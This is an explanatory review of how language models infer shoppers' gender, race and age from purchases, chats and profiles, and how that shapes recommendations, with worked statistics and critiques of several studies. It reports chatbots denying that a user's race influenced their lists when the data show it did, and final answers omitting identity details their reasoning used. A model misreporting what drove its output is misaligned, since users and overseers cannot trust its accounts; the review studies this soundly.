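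For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 500 questions, including a pricing survey, from 2,058 Americans. *Synthetic Personalities* puts the accuracy of twins built from these answers at about 72%, or 88% of the rate at which people reproduced their own earlier answers. These figures don't show how much the 500 answers contributed beyond demographics.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as luxury goods, privacy and hidden fees, and compared their answers with those of their digital twins, which mainly ran on GPT-4.1.

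| Measure | Demographics only | Person's own answers added | Same person, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues: identical answers on social attitudes | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Park and colleagues: average error in money games (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Peng and colleagues: closeness to the person's answer (1 is perfect) | 0.746 | 0.748 | – |
| Peng and colleagues: correlation across people | 0.145 | 0.197 | – |

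In the study by Peng and colleagues, giving the twins hundreds of a person's answers did not bring their predictions closer to that person's actual response. Even a model given no information about the person scored 0.734 for closeness, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation did improve, so the twins became somewhat better at ranking people. Suppose two customers rate their interest in a product 2 and 4 out of 7. Predictions of 3 and 5 are no closer than predicting 3 for both, but they show which customer is more interested. Better ranking helps a shop choose whom to send an offer, but not estimate how many people will accept it.

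The large gain on social attitudes probably depended a lot on how closely the data matched the questions. Park and colleagues removed questions that repeated the interview or survey, but they estimate that the interviews still contain the answer to about one question in ten and evidence for inferring the answer to another four in ten. In the money games, where the participants' life stories were less relevant, the extra data brought no improvement, and the model did no better than guessing the average choice. A newer model doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and found at best modest performance. If the match between data and question matters this much, past grocery orders should predict next week's groceries well but the choice of a first bicycle poorly.

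In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins rated online ad targeting as less intrusive than the real people did, and their answers indicated less use of Netflix and TikTok. The twins also failed to reproduce the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it is the middle one of three. A company testing a price range on twins could therefore underestimate demand for its mid-priced product.

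Accuracy also differed between groups. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. Park and colleagues found that richer data reduced the accuracy gap between education groups from 6.9 to 2.7 percentage points and between income groups from 3.7 to 2.6. But the gap between people who attend religious services more and less often grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, and using interviews alone widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points.

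The two studies also disagree about stereotyping. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers from Peng and colleagues' twins were on average 0.25 away from the real person's answers, but only 0.13 from those the model gave when it knew just the person's demographics. Some of that closeness is to be expected because the same model produced both sets of answers. But the twins' answers were further (0.18) from those the model gave with no personal information, so demographics seem to explain part of the closeness.

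Park and colleagues' simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed with the person more often than with a demographic prediction, by 3.6 points. Those based on a short self-description agreed more often with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 points. Enough relevant detail can apparently outweigh the stereotype, but a short self-description does not provide that much.

### Reading a group into the record

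Behavioural data don't stop a model from reasoning about groups, because it can guess the group from the behaviour. The PAARS prompt instructs the model to do this, and to make its best guess where it is unsure. In one illustrative example, a customer buys hiking boots and a guide to solo travel, and the model infers that the customer is single, citing the travel book. But married people also travel alone, and the book could be a present. Once "single" is in the persona, the model may treat it as a fact and pass over a tent for two.

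Such guesses can also help. One customer searched for "adjustable knee brace for women" before viewing a knee brace. When the model had to guess her search, it suggested "knee brace for pain relief" without a persona and "knee brace for women" with one. Sex is relevant to the fit of a brace, but the same guess about her sex could mislead the model about which drill she wants. Leaving out the written profile may not solve the problem, since a model may infer a shopper's sex from her purchases without being prompted to.

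### Changing only the stated group

One way to detect this kind of reasoning is to give a model the same history several times and change only the group it is told the person belongs to. *FAIDER* (2026) states the condition formally. For a history x and any two groups a and a′, the recommendations y should satisfy

distance between y(x, a) and y(x, a′) ≤ ε

where the distance is between the embeddings of the two lists and ε is a small tolerance.

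Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, ran a test of this kind on six families of open models, using histories of up to 20 books, films or games. The two prompts in each pair differed only in a phrase such as "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man". They scored the change in the top ten recommendations from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. Most average scores were between 0.40 and 0.98, so one sentence about the user can evidently change much of the list even when the model also has the user's history. Changing the stated race had the largest effect.

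Lists can also change for reasons unrelated to the group, such as a difference in length or format. Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026), in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, reduce this problem by restricting the model to titles in a film catalogue and keeping every list to ten items. They also warn that a changed list does not by itself prove discrimination. A test on products therefore needs human data for comparison, as with the matched photographs.

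A retailer could take real histories, remove the latest purchase and run each history three times: with no stated sex, with "woman" and with "man". The products on offer, their pictures and their order should stay the same. The right comparison is with real women and men who have similar histories, as these invented figures for buying a power drill show:

| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
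| All customers | 35% | 10% | 25 points |
| Customers who often buy screws, sandpaper and saw blades | 62% | 58% | 4 points |
| Model given such a history, with only the stated sex changed | 70% | 40% | 30 points |

Men buy far more drills than women overall, but the gap nearly disappears among people who already buy woodworking supplies. Once the retailer knows a customer's purchase history, knowing their sex adds little. The model still predicts a 30-point gap between men and women with this history, so it is in effect counting the same difference twice. A researcher who compared that gap with the 25-point gap among all customers would wrongly conclude that the model was nearly correct.

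The run with no stated sex can show whether the model has inferred the customer's sex from the record. If the model gives a 41% chance of buying the drill in that run, almost the same as for "woman" and far from the figure for "man", it may have assumed that the customer is a woman. Adding an irrelevant fact, such as whether the customer number is odd or even, would show how much the answer changes just because the prompt is different.

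A retailer that finds a problem may not be able to fix it the same way for every group. Goksu and colleagues tried balancing the groups in a recommender's training data. Balancing by age narrowed some differences in accuracy between age groups with little downside, but balancing by gender made the recommendations less accurate without improving any of the gender measures.

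## Guessing who a shopper is from what they buy or say

A model can guess a shopper's gender from their purchases or conversation, even when nobody has stated it, and the guess can influence what it recommends. The guess may be right for most shoppers, but the others then get recommendations based partly on the wrong gender.

### Gender from an Amazon history

*The LLM Wears Prada* (Luca, Beneduce and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models guess a shopper's gender from their purchases. The data came from Americans who had donated their Amazon purchase records for 2018 to 2022 and answered a questionnaire. The researchers kept the 1,781 women and 1,668 men who did not share an account, with about 272 purchases each. They gave each shopper's purchase list to five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 3 27B, and asked them to name the buyer's gender and briefly explain why.

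The models' F1 scores were between 0.67 and 0.70. F1 combines precision (here, the share of people labelled women who are women) with recall (the share of all women whom the model labels correctly):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The paper doesn't state whether its F1 covers one gender or averages over both, which greatly affects what a score of 0.70 means. Answering "woman" every time would give a precision of 0.516 and a recall of 1, so the F1 for women would be 0.68. If the paper reports the F1 for women alone, the models did hardly better than that constant answer. Averaged over both genders, the constant answer would score only 0.34 and coin flips about 0.50, so 0.70 would show moderate skill.

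The models also seem to have guessed one gender much more often than the other. Luca and colleagues report Jensen-Shannon divergences of 0.09 to 0.14 between the real gender split and the guessed one. The models gave more than 80% of buyers the same gender if these figures come from the standard formula, or closer to 60% or 70% if they are square roots, which some software reports instead.

Some of the weakness probably comes from the lists' use of Amazon's category codes instead of product names. A book on meditation and one on engine repair would both appear as "ABIS_BOOK". Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito (2026), in *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"*, gave product titles from the same Amazon data to a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, which had an F1 of 0.81 for gender, averaged over both genders. Because the model also changed, the comparison doesn't show how much of the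 improvement came from the titles.

Purchases revealed less about most other attributes. Qwen's age guesses were off by 8.2 years on average, and it did no better than chance at identifying people who had lost a job. It was much better at identifying people who had recently had a child, with an AUC of 0.79, presumably because new parents buy things that few others need.

### Which products a model links to women or men

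To find out which products the models treated as signs of gender, Luca and colleagues calculated the log-odds ratio for each product category twice, first with the buyers' real gender and then with the model's guesses. A positive value means that the product is more common in women's purchase histories, and a negative value that it is more common in men's. The following invented example shows how a model can amplify a real difference:

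| | Labelled women | Of these, bought the item | Labelled men | Of these, bought the item | Log-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gender | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 0.54 |
| Model's guess | 1,500 | 450 (30%) | 500 | 50 (10%) | 1.35 |

The same 500 people bought the item in both rows, but the model labelled most of the male buyers as women. This raises the odds ratio from 1.71 to 3.86 and its logarithm from 0.54 to 1.35.

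Bras had a log-odds ratio of 1.63 in the real data and 2.36 in Gemma's guesses, so the odds ratio roughly doubled, from about 5 to about 11. GPT-4o also amplified the difference (2.01), but Llama 3.3 (1.62) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.48) did not.

This kind of amplification can occur even when the model's information about the product is accurate, as in the 60 and 40 per cent example. If a model has learned only that 90% of an item's buyers are women, its best guess for every buyer is "woman".

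Errors in direction are better evidence of a stereotype. In the real data, women were more likely than men to have bought DVD players (1.83) and vehicle lift kits (2.28), which raise a car's body. All five models linked DVD players to men, with values between −0.47 and −1.08, and four also linked lift kits to men. Men were more likely to have bought medical supplies (−1.21), but every model linked these products to women.

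These reversals still call for some caution. The paper describes its minimum of 33 as entries per product category in one place and as purchases per user in another. If the minimum applied to users, a category could have had only a handful of buyers. With so many categories, a few would then show a surprising gender difference by chance.

The models' explanations were also inconsistent. Gemma treated books as neutral in one explanation, but in another it counted them as evidence that the shopper was a woman because they were "likely books with themes appealing to women", although it had been given only the category code. Gemma labelled one man a woman partly because he had bought tooth whitener and skin cleanser, products that 17.2% of the men in the data had bought.

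### Asking for an answer without stereotypes

Luca and colleagues repeated the test, this time asking the models to give an unbiased answer and not rely on stereotypes. F1 fell by 0.008 on average, and the models gave no answer in 2.2% (QwQ 32B) to 7.1% (GPT-4o) of cases. The instruction is hard to follow because a model guessing gender from product categories has little to use except differences between groups.

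The instruction mainly changed which products the models relied on. Gemma's strongest signs of a man had included computer hardware and steering wheels, but now included socks and home organisers. For women, tea and backpacks replaced bras and skin serum at the top of the list. Gemma had first cited one male buyer's trousers among the evidence that he was a woman, but with the instruction it cited his buying more trousers than skirts or dresses as evidence that he was a man.

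Some of the changes made the associations less accurate. Llama's value for bras fell from 1.62, almost exactly the real figure, to 0.28. GPT-4o's mistaken link between DVD players and men grew stronger, from −0.88 to −2.06. The second prompt also lacked the request for an explanation, so the instruction may not account for all of these changes.

All five models are now old. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026) tested similar instructions in recommendations, though with small models that are also old. The models received ten jobs or news stories from a person's history and suggested five more. The prompt referred to the person as "this user", with a pronoun such as "her", or by a role such as "a senior citizen". The researchers measured how much each wording changed the suggestions and treated uneven changes across groups as unfair.

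In the best case, asking Llama 3.1 to reflect on possible biases reduced this unevenness between age groups by 74% in its job suggestions. But for gender, both general instructions made the overlap between job lists more uneven in all three models. Telling the models specifically to avoid gender bias reduced the unevenness in two of them and increased it in the third. Some corrections also went too far, such as when a model given the pronoun "her" recommended mainly news about women.

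### What a hobby suggests about a user

A customer who asks a shopping assistant for advice also gives it clues about who they are. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) wrote 14,000 artificial conversations to study how three small open models respond to such clues. The simulated users asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that research associates with particular groups, such as miso soup with Asian people and beer with men. Some users first stated their age, gender, race or income level.

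The researchers examined the models' internal states with linear probes. At each stage of processing, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers. For each group, a linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The probe predicts the group with the highest score.

Suppose the list has only two numbers, 1 and 2. If the weights for "man" are 2 and −1, the score is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. If the weights for "woman" are −1 and 1, the score is 1 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = 1, which is higher, so the probe predicts a woman. Neplenbroek and colleagues found the weights using introductions whose right answer they knew, such as "Hello, I'm a woman", and others that gave no personal information. They then applied the probes to the conversations.

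When users had not stated their race but discussed stereotypically Asian topics, the probe for Gemma 2 predicted an Asian user in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users had stated. When users gave their gender and then mentioned interests associated with another gender, the probe for Llama predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations, depending on the combination of groups.

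Asking a model directly is a poor way to find out what it assumes about a user. When users who had not stated their group asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of conversations. Less direct questions revealed more. For example, after a conversation about stereotypically Asian topics, a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

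Some of these inferences may be reasonable, because the researchers' list mixed stereotypes with groups' actual preferences. A probe may also just be responding to related vocabulary. It learned from introductions that contained the word "Asian", so it may react to "miso soup" even if the model does not use that information about the user in its answer. The festival story shows that the information can affect an answer, but the researchers did not test whether it changes product recommendations.

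### Correcting the internal picture

Neplenbroek and colleagues propose correcting the model by adding the probe's weights for the right group to the model's internal numbers. In the two-number example, adding the weights for "man" changes 1 and 2 to 3 and 1. The score for "man" becomes 5 and the score for "woman" becomes −2, so the probe now predicts "man". The researchers multiplied the weights by a factor to control the strength of the correction. If the factor was too large, the model answered with only the name of the group.

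The correction worked well when users had stated their group. At the end of conversations full of conflicting stereotypes, the model rated the stated group most likely in more than 77% of cases, and in every case for many groups. But when users had not stated a group, pushing the model towards "no information" generally made it mention the stereotyped group more often when answering indirect questions. Most shopping conversations are of this second kind, since few customers begin by stating their gender or race.

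Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tried removing the signal instead. They compared a model's internal numbers in matched conversations with and without a cue, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, an African American holiday. The average difference gave them a direction associated with race, gender or age. They then changed the model's internal state while it recommended films:

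new state = h − α (v · h) v

Here h is the list of internal numbers, v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and v · h measures how far h extends along v. An α of 1 removes exactly the part of h that lies along v. The strongest results used an α of 5, which goes far beyond removal and leaves four times the original amount pointing the opposite way.

At that strength, the intervention moved Qwen3-8B's recommendations away from those for the cued group, by up to nine times as much as an instruction to ignore the attribute did. The instruction sometimes moved Mistral 7B's recommendations closer to the stereotype. The intervention lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.8 percentage points.

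However, Yan and colleagues found that the number of films fitting a stereotype fell significantly in only seven of 18 tests. Recommendations related to another attribute, such as gender when the target was race, stayed unchanged in only three of those seven. It is also unclear how much of the original effect came from inferring the user's identity. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa may get films about Black Americans because the model continues the topic. In that case, removing the signal could make recommendations less relevant to what the user had been discussing.

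### Real chat histories and profiles

Real conversations contain many more clues than these scripts. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age or gender, then had Llama 3.3 70B guess those facts from the remaining messages. For gender, it reached an F1 of 0.76, weighted by the size of each group, compared with 0.52 for always answering "man" and 0.64 for a simpler trained model.

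Llama was much less accurate for women than for men, correctly identifying 50% of the women and 89% of the men. In its explanations, it often treated questions about software, Linux or finance as signs of a man. It also placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket, and it explained some of its guesses by treating interest in modern technology as a sign of youth. A shopping assistant that made the same guesses could serve many men adequately but give a female programmer recommendations meant for a man.

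*Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) lists names, occupations and styles of language among the sources of inferred attributes. A model may also look outside the conversation. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models only usernames from the social network X. GPT-4o and o3 searched for the accounts and guessed their owners' age, gender, social class and politics. They guessed even for test accounts that X had suspended, which showed only a name and a picture.

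### How a guess can reinforce itself

A shop that acts on guesses about who its customers are can create a feedback loop. It guesses a customer's group from their purchases, then shows them products it associates with that group. The customer buys some of those products, and these purchases appear to confirm the original guess.

Suppose a shop has no idea of a customer's gender, and he buys an item that women buy 1.5 times as often as men. The odds that he is a woman are now 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. The shop fills his page with products that are popular with women, and he buys four of them. In the shop's older data, women bought each of these 1.5 times as often as men too, so the shop multiplies the odds by 1.5 each time:

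1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 7.6, or a probability of 88%

But the older data come from people who saw a different page. If men and women buy at the same rate from the page he saw, his last four purchases are not evidence of his gender, and the probability should still be 60%. The shop has counted the effect of its own recommendations as evidence about the customer. Those recommendations have also replaced products suggested by his earlier purchases, so his own history has less influence on what he sees and buys next.

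No published study appears to have followed this whole loop, but there is evidence for its separate steps. Luca and colleagues show that models infer gender from purchases, and *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* examines how suggestions change when a model is given a person's gender or race. The earlier tests by Lu and colleagues showed that stating a person's group can change much of a recommendation list even when the model also has that person's history.

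Recommendations, including advertisements, can reveal something about the person who receives them. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) used the advertisements that 891 Australians had seen on Facebook. A multimodal model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, described the pictures and text, then guessed each person's gender from the descriptions. It was right for 75% of people, compared with about 64% for always guessing the more common gender in the sample. But Facebook's system had already tailored the advertisements to each user, so the model may partly have recovered Facebook's own guess. A shop that used a guess from advertisements to confirm one based on purchases would not necessarily be adding independent evidence.

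Part of such a system is already in commercial use. Mitsuhashi and colleagues describe a major Japanese bank that infers attributes of tens of millions of customers for marketing. To save money, the model interprets about 50,000 common payment patterns instead of individual histories, and everyone with the same pattern receives the same attributes. Each free-text description has a score for how widely it should apply. For example, for payments to a firm that offers babysitting, housekeeping and care for the elderly, the description of a busy working parent scores 0.45 and that of someone caring for an older relative scores 0.25.

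Keeping these scores can limit the damage from a wrong guess. If 0.45 were an accurate probability, a bank that stored only "working parent" would be wrong about more than half of these customers. Mitsuhashi and colleagues do not claim the scores are accurate probabilities, and they tested the scores only on the Amazon data. In that data, higher scores helped identify people with diabetes and people who used wheelchairs, but did not clearly help identify people who had become pregnant.

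A retailer can also try to remove the shopper's group from the calculation. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) describes a method that suppresses information about a chosen user attribute inside a recommender. In tests on two datasets, the method made users' attributes harder to infer while keeping recommendation quality competitive. A simpler precaution is to record which purchases followed a recommendation and give them less weight in later guesses about the customer.

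## Recommending products to people of a named race or gender

A shopping assistant sometimes knows a user's race or gender because the user mentioned it when asking for advice or because an app stored it in a profile. Xu, Potka and Thomo tested what a model recommends when it receives only a person's race and gender in *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*.

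Researchers told GPT-4o to imagine recommending products to one of 15 groups, each combining one of five races with one of three genders (man, woman or nonbinary). The model had to list ten kinds of product, without brand names, and explain each choice in two sentences. They repeated this 15 times for each group, which produced 225 lists. The work first appeared in a 2025 conference volume, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

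### The words that set groups apart

Using a method called Marked Words, Xu and colleagues looked for words that appeared unusually often in the product names for one group:

| Group | Distinctive words |
|---|---|
| Asian | facial, cream, tea, bb (a tinted face cream), sheet, green, masks, rice |
| Black | hair, oil, body, beard, face, balm, lotion, lip, conditioner, wash |
| Latino | none |
| Middle Eastern | smartphone, traditional, air, purifier, perfume |
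| White | water, bottle, reusable, headphones, noise-cancelling, smartwatch |
| Nonbinary | inclusive, gender-neutral, reusable, water, bottle, skincare, clothing, comfortable, products, fragrance |

The results for women and men are unusable because the paper's table and text are inconsistent. The table lists no distinctive words for women and eight for men, including "shaver" and "bluetooth". The text lists none for men, and for women it lists the same six words that the table lists for White people.

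Xu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify which of two groups a list was for, using the list and its explanations. It was right 98% of the time for race and 70% for gender, compared with about 50% for guessing. The gender figure varied widely between tests, with a standard deviation of 21 points.

The classifier could reach 98% accuracy even if the lists had most of their products in common. If nine of the ten products were always the same, but every list for Asian people included a rice cooker and no list for White people did, it could be right every time. Its input also included the explanations, which the prompt required to suit the group. The researchers first deleted pronouns and words such as "Asian", but a word like "cultural" could still reveal the group.

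### Calculating the score for "rice"

For each word, Marked Words calculates a log-odds ratio and divides it by its estimated uncertainty to get a z-score. If two groups use a word equally often, its z-score will fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about one time in 20.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the method with a few short example lists. "Rice" appears 14 times among what they count as 25 words for Asian women, and never among 12 words for White men. Because of the zero, the method adds a small constant to each count. The constant is the word's share of all the words in the example, which they calculate as 14 / 39 = 0.359. The odds of "rice" against any other word are then:

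Asian women: (14 + 0.359) / (11 + 0.641) = 1.233

White men: (0 + 0.359) / (12 + 0.641) = 0.0284

log-odds ratio = ln(1.233) − ln(0.0284) = 3.77

The variance, which measures the uncertainty, is the sum of 1 divided by each of these four adjusted counts:

1/14.359 + 1/11.641 + 1/0.359 + 1/12.641 = 3.02

z = 3.77 / √3.02 = 2.17

Xu and colleagues report a z-score of 2.28 instead. They replace 0.359 with 0.5 in part of the variance calculation, and their log-odds ratio changes from 3.774 to 3.422 without explanation. They also miscounted the words in the example lists, which contain 28 for Asian women and 40 in total. The correct totals give a z-score of 2.03.

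All three scores are above 1.96, so "rice" counts as distinctive by any of them. But the constant added to the zero contributes 2.79 of the total variance of 3.02. With a constant of 0.1, the score would be 1.57 and "rice" would not count as distinctive.

In GPT-4o's actual lists, "rice" and "masks" both scored 2.003, and "smartphone" scored 1.984. Xu and colleagues describe no correction for testing many words, so scores this close to the 1.96 cutoff may be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for "body" for Black people (3.808) and "inclusive" for nonbinary people (3.962).

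### Different lists are not necessarily wrong

Xu and colleagues conclude that the recommendations may reinforce stereotypes. However, their prompt asked the model why members of the group "would need or benefit from" each product. A model that follows this instruction well will choose products specific to the group, so the test partly measures how well the model follows instructions. They also did not compare the recommendations with real purchases. Hair care products differ by hair type, for example, so recommending more hair oil to Black customers could be appropriate.

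A better test would have the model choose ten products for each group from a fixed catalogue, and have people from those groups do the same for themselves. Suppose 40% of Black shoppers and 15% of White shoppers pick hair oil, while the model puts it in 95% of lists for Black people and 5% of lists for White people. The model is right about which group picks hair oil more often, but it widens the gap from 25 percentage points to 90. Repeating the request, once without naming a group and once without the question about need, would show how much each affects the model's choices.

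That test concerns groups. To find out whether tailoring helps individuals, researchers could show each participant three unlabelled lists and ask which is most useful. One list would be written for the participant's own group, one for another group and one for nobody in particular.

### Universities and neighbourhoods

In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent about 120,000 artificial requests to seven chatbots, all now old, asking them to recommend American universities or neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. They chose these topics so that they could compare the recommendations with government statistics. Some requests stated the user's race ("keep in mind, I am Black"), some only hinted at it through dialect or a mention of something associated with a group, and the rest gave no sign of it.

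Each list's score was the average share of people of the user's race in the recommended places. For a Black user, a list of two neighbourhoods that are 20% and 40% Black would score 30%. Stating the user's race raised the score substantially for Black, Hispanic and Asian users but hardly changed it for White users. Mentioning things associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had little or none.

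The explanations differed too. Even when only the dialect varied, the chatbots called neighbourhoods "chef-friendly" for Hispanic users and "foodie-friendly" for Asian ones. The chatbots mentioned "agricultural" programmes more often to Black users who stated their race, possibly just because several historically Black universities have that word in their names.

The models also recommended a much narrower range of neighbourhoods than people live in. Normalised entropy, the measure of variety used for the design tests, was between 0.11 and 0.53 for the lists given to users who said they were Black, compared with 0.77 for where Black residents actually live. Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest score, and the neighbourhoods it recommended contain only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents.

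Lists for White users were also narrow, with scores of 0.22 to 0.62 compared with a real-world score of 0.87. The comparison covers only requests that stated a race, so it can't show how much stating a race narrowed the lists. A good adviser also shouldn't necessarily match the census. Where Black Americans live partly reflects redlining, which denied them housing outside certain areas, so a list that matched the census perfectly could repeat past discrimination in where it steers a family.

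### Asking whether race made a difference

After each list, Kantharuban and colleagues asked the chatbot whether the user's race had influenced it. The table shows the average Black share of the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users, according to the chatbot's answer:

| Chatbot | Said race had an influence | Said it had none | Request gave no sign of race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 15.9% | 12.5% |
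| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 17.1% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.8% | 17.8% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.2% | 11.7% | 7.2% |

If the denials were accurate, the second and third columns would match. Kantharuban and colleagues found significant differences in every chatbot, but not in every list. For example, the figures for GPT-4o mini's university recommendations to Black users were 11.18% and 11.17%.

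When a non-White user had stated their race, the chatbots nearly always acknowledged that it had influenced their recommendations. They did so in at most 7.7% of cases when race was only implied in the request, which is when users were least likely to suspect an influence. The omission need not be deliberate, because the model generates its reply as new text, which may not describe how it produced the earlier list.

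Newer models often write out their reasoning before answering, but the answer may leave out personal details that the reasoning mentioned. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), a study of requests for computer code, references to the user's nationality were 21.6 percentage points less common in the final answers than in the reasoning. Some of this drop is harmless, because code seldom has a reason to mention nationality, but someone who reads only the answer may not learn that the reasoning mentioned it.

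### Names, dialects and other hints

Recommenders responded to hints about race before chatbots became popular. In *Unintended Bias in Language Model-driven Conversational Recommendation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) studied a restaurant recommender based on BERT, an earlier language model. It suggested more low-priced places when a request mentioned a name associated with Black Americans, as in a reservation for Keisha. They call this unintended bias, a systematic shift caused by a detail that expresses no preference. The name might not even be the user's, since Keisha could be a friend.

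Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test with products in *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*. They gave six open models lists of Walmart products, with 100 from each of seven categories, and wrote their requests for 20 recommendations in Southern American English, Indian English or a mixture of Hindi and English. When the request mixed Hindi and English, Llama 3.1 70B chose more sports, home, clothing and exercise products and fewer beauty and personal care products. Recommendations from OpenAI's gpt-oss models changed least.

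The effect was easier to interpret for restaurants, where half the options were Indian and half American. Llama 3.1 70B recommended 5.9 more Indian restaurants out of 20 for the mixture than for Southern English, and 3.8 more for Indian English than for Southern English. But the study did not test standard English, so part of the gap may come from Southern phrasing shifting recommendations towards American food. Some questions also differed in meaning. For example, one Southern question asked for "down-home restaurants". Venkateswaran and colleagues did not compare the recommendations with what speakers of each dialect buy, so the product shifts could reflect stereotypes, real differences or reactions to particular words.

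*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) warns that text converted from standard English into African American English produces weaker effects than real examples. The small dialect effect that Kantharuban and colleagues found may therefore be an underestimate.

A result for one signal of race or gender may not apply to another. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled race and gender through names, earlier conversations and direct statements, and also signalled race through dialect. They measured how each signal changed the answers to questions about health, salaries and the law. Changes for the same race correlated only about 0.66 across different signals, while changes for Black and White users correlated 0.98 when the signal was the same. GPT-5.2's legal advice was more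 favourable to Black users with some signals and less favourable with others.

Direct statements seem to drive most of the differences between personas, more than names or conversation histories do (*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, 2026). The lists that Xu and colleagues collected come from direct statements, so they reveal little about a customer whose profile contains only a first name.

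### Who benefits when identity is left out

Removing race and gender from the request prevents the model from using a stated identity, but its default recommendations still suit some people better than others.

Suppose 80% of a shop's customers have straight hair, and the shop recommends its most popular shampoo to everybody. That shampoo will suit straight hair, so most of the mistaken recommendations will go to the other 20%. The policy still looks neutral because the shop ignores who its customers are.

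Kantharuban and colleagues found a similar imbalance. White users got much the same university and neighbourhood recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, while other users got recommendations that reflected their race only if they revealed it. Removing race from the requests would therefore have made little difference to White users. Whether it would have harmed the others depends on whether they wanted race to affect their recommendations, which can't be determined from artificial requests.

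Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, found signs that film recommendations default to a Western user. They had small versions of Google's Gemma 3 pick 20 films from a list of 500. When the request didn't describe the user, 91.3% of the chosen films were Western, close to the 94.0% for "an American" and far above the 22.0% for "a Japanese". They don't state the share of Western films in the full list, so the 91.3% may partly reflect what was available.

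Recommendations for a user of unstated gender also resembled those for a man. Action films made up 35.0% of recommendations when the request gave no gender, 32.0% for "a male", 18.0% for "a female" and 14.8% for "a girl". A woman would therefore get better recommendations by leaving out her gender if she likes action films, but by stating it if she dislikes them. Andre and colleagues found that stating the preference directly, by adding that the user was an action film fan, made the lists for different groups more alike. A shop that asks customers about their taste therefore has less need to rely on a default user or a stereotype.

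### When does a stated identity help?

Andre and colleagues ask whether recommending Italian films to someone who speaks Italian is personalisation or bias. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that identity should influence recommendations only when the user wants it to, but that ignoring identity when it matters to the user denies some people a service that others get by default.

The difficulty is recognising what the user wants, which depends on the product as well as the wording of the request. Someone who mentions being Black while asking about sunscreen may want one that doesn't leave a pale film on dark skin. The same remark in a request for headphones gives the model no useful information about sound or fit. A model that treats every mention of race as a request for "Black products" will get the headphones request wrong.

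*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models that accept speech follow the rule about explicit requests. In one part, the models had to tailor a product to the speaker by choosing between options that differed only in a label, such as "Men's" or "Women's" on a razor. They chose the matching version for 66% of female voices but only 51% of male ones, although they could usually identify a speaker's gender when asked. Stating the gender in text made their choices much more accurate.

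But stating a speaker's gender or age also led to more stereotyped answers in separate questions where these were irrelevant, by 4.7 percentage points for women and 20.1 for elderly speakers. Models that showed less gender stereotyping also tended to tailor less when asked. The razor test is narrow because matching a label is much easier than knowing which razor a person would prefer.

Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, tried to separate what people can afford from assumptions about their taste in restaurants. Five models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each chose ten restaurants from the same 100 for each of 320 invented users. Typical spending was more than twice as high at the restaurants recommended to the richest users as at those recommended to the poorest. The models recommended slightly cheaper restaurants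 to women than to men. The profiles did not include race.

The researchers then gave every user the same generous budget. Eight of the 13 differences between groups remained, and the richest users' restaurants still cost $13.30 more per transaction than the poorest users', so affordability can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues interpret the remaining differences as bias, which goes a little too far, because richer people may prefer expensive restaurants even when everyone has the same budget.

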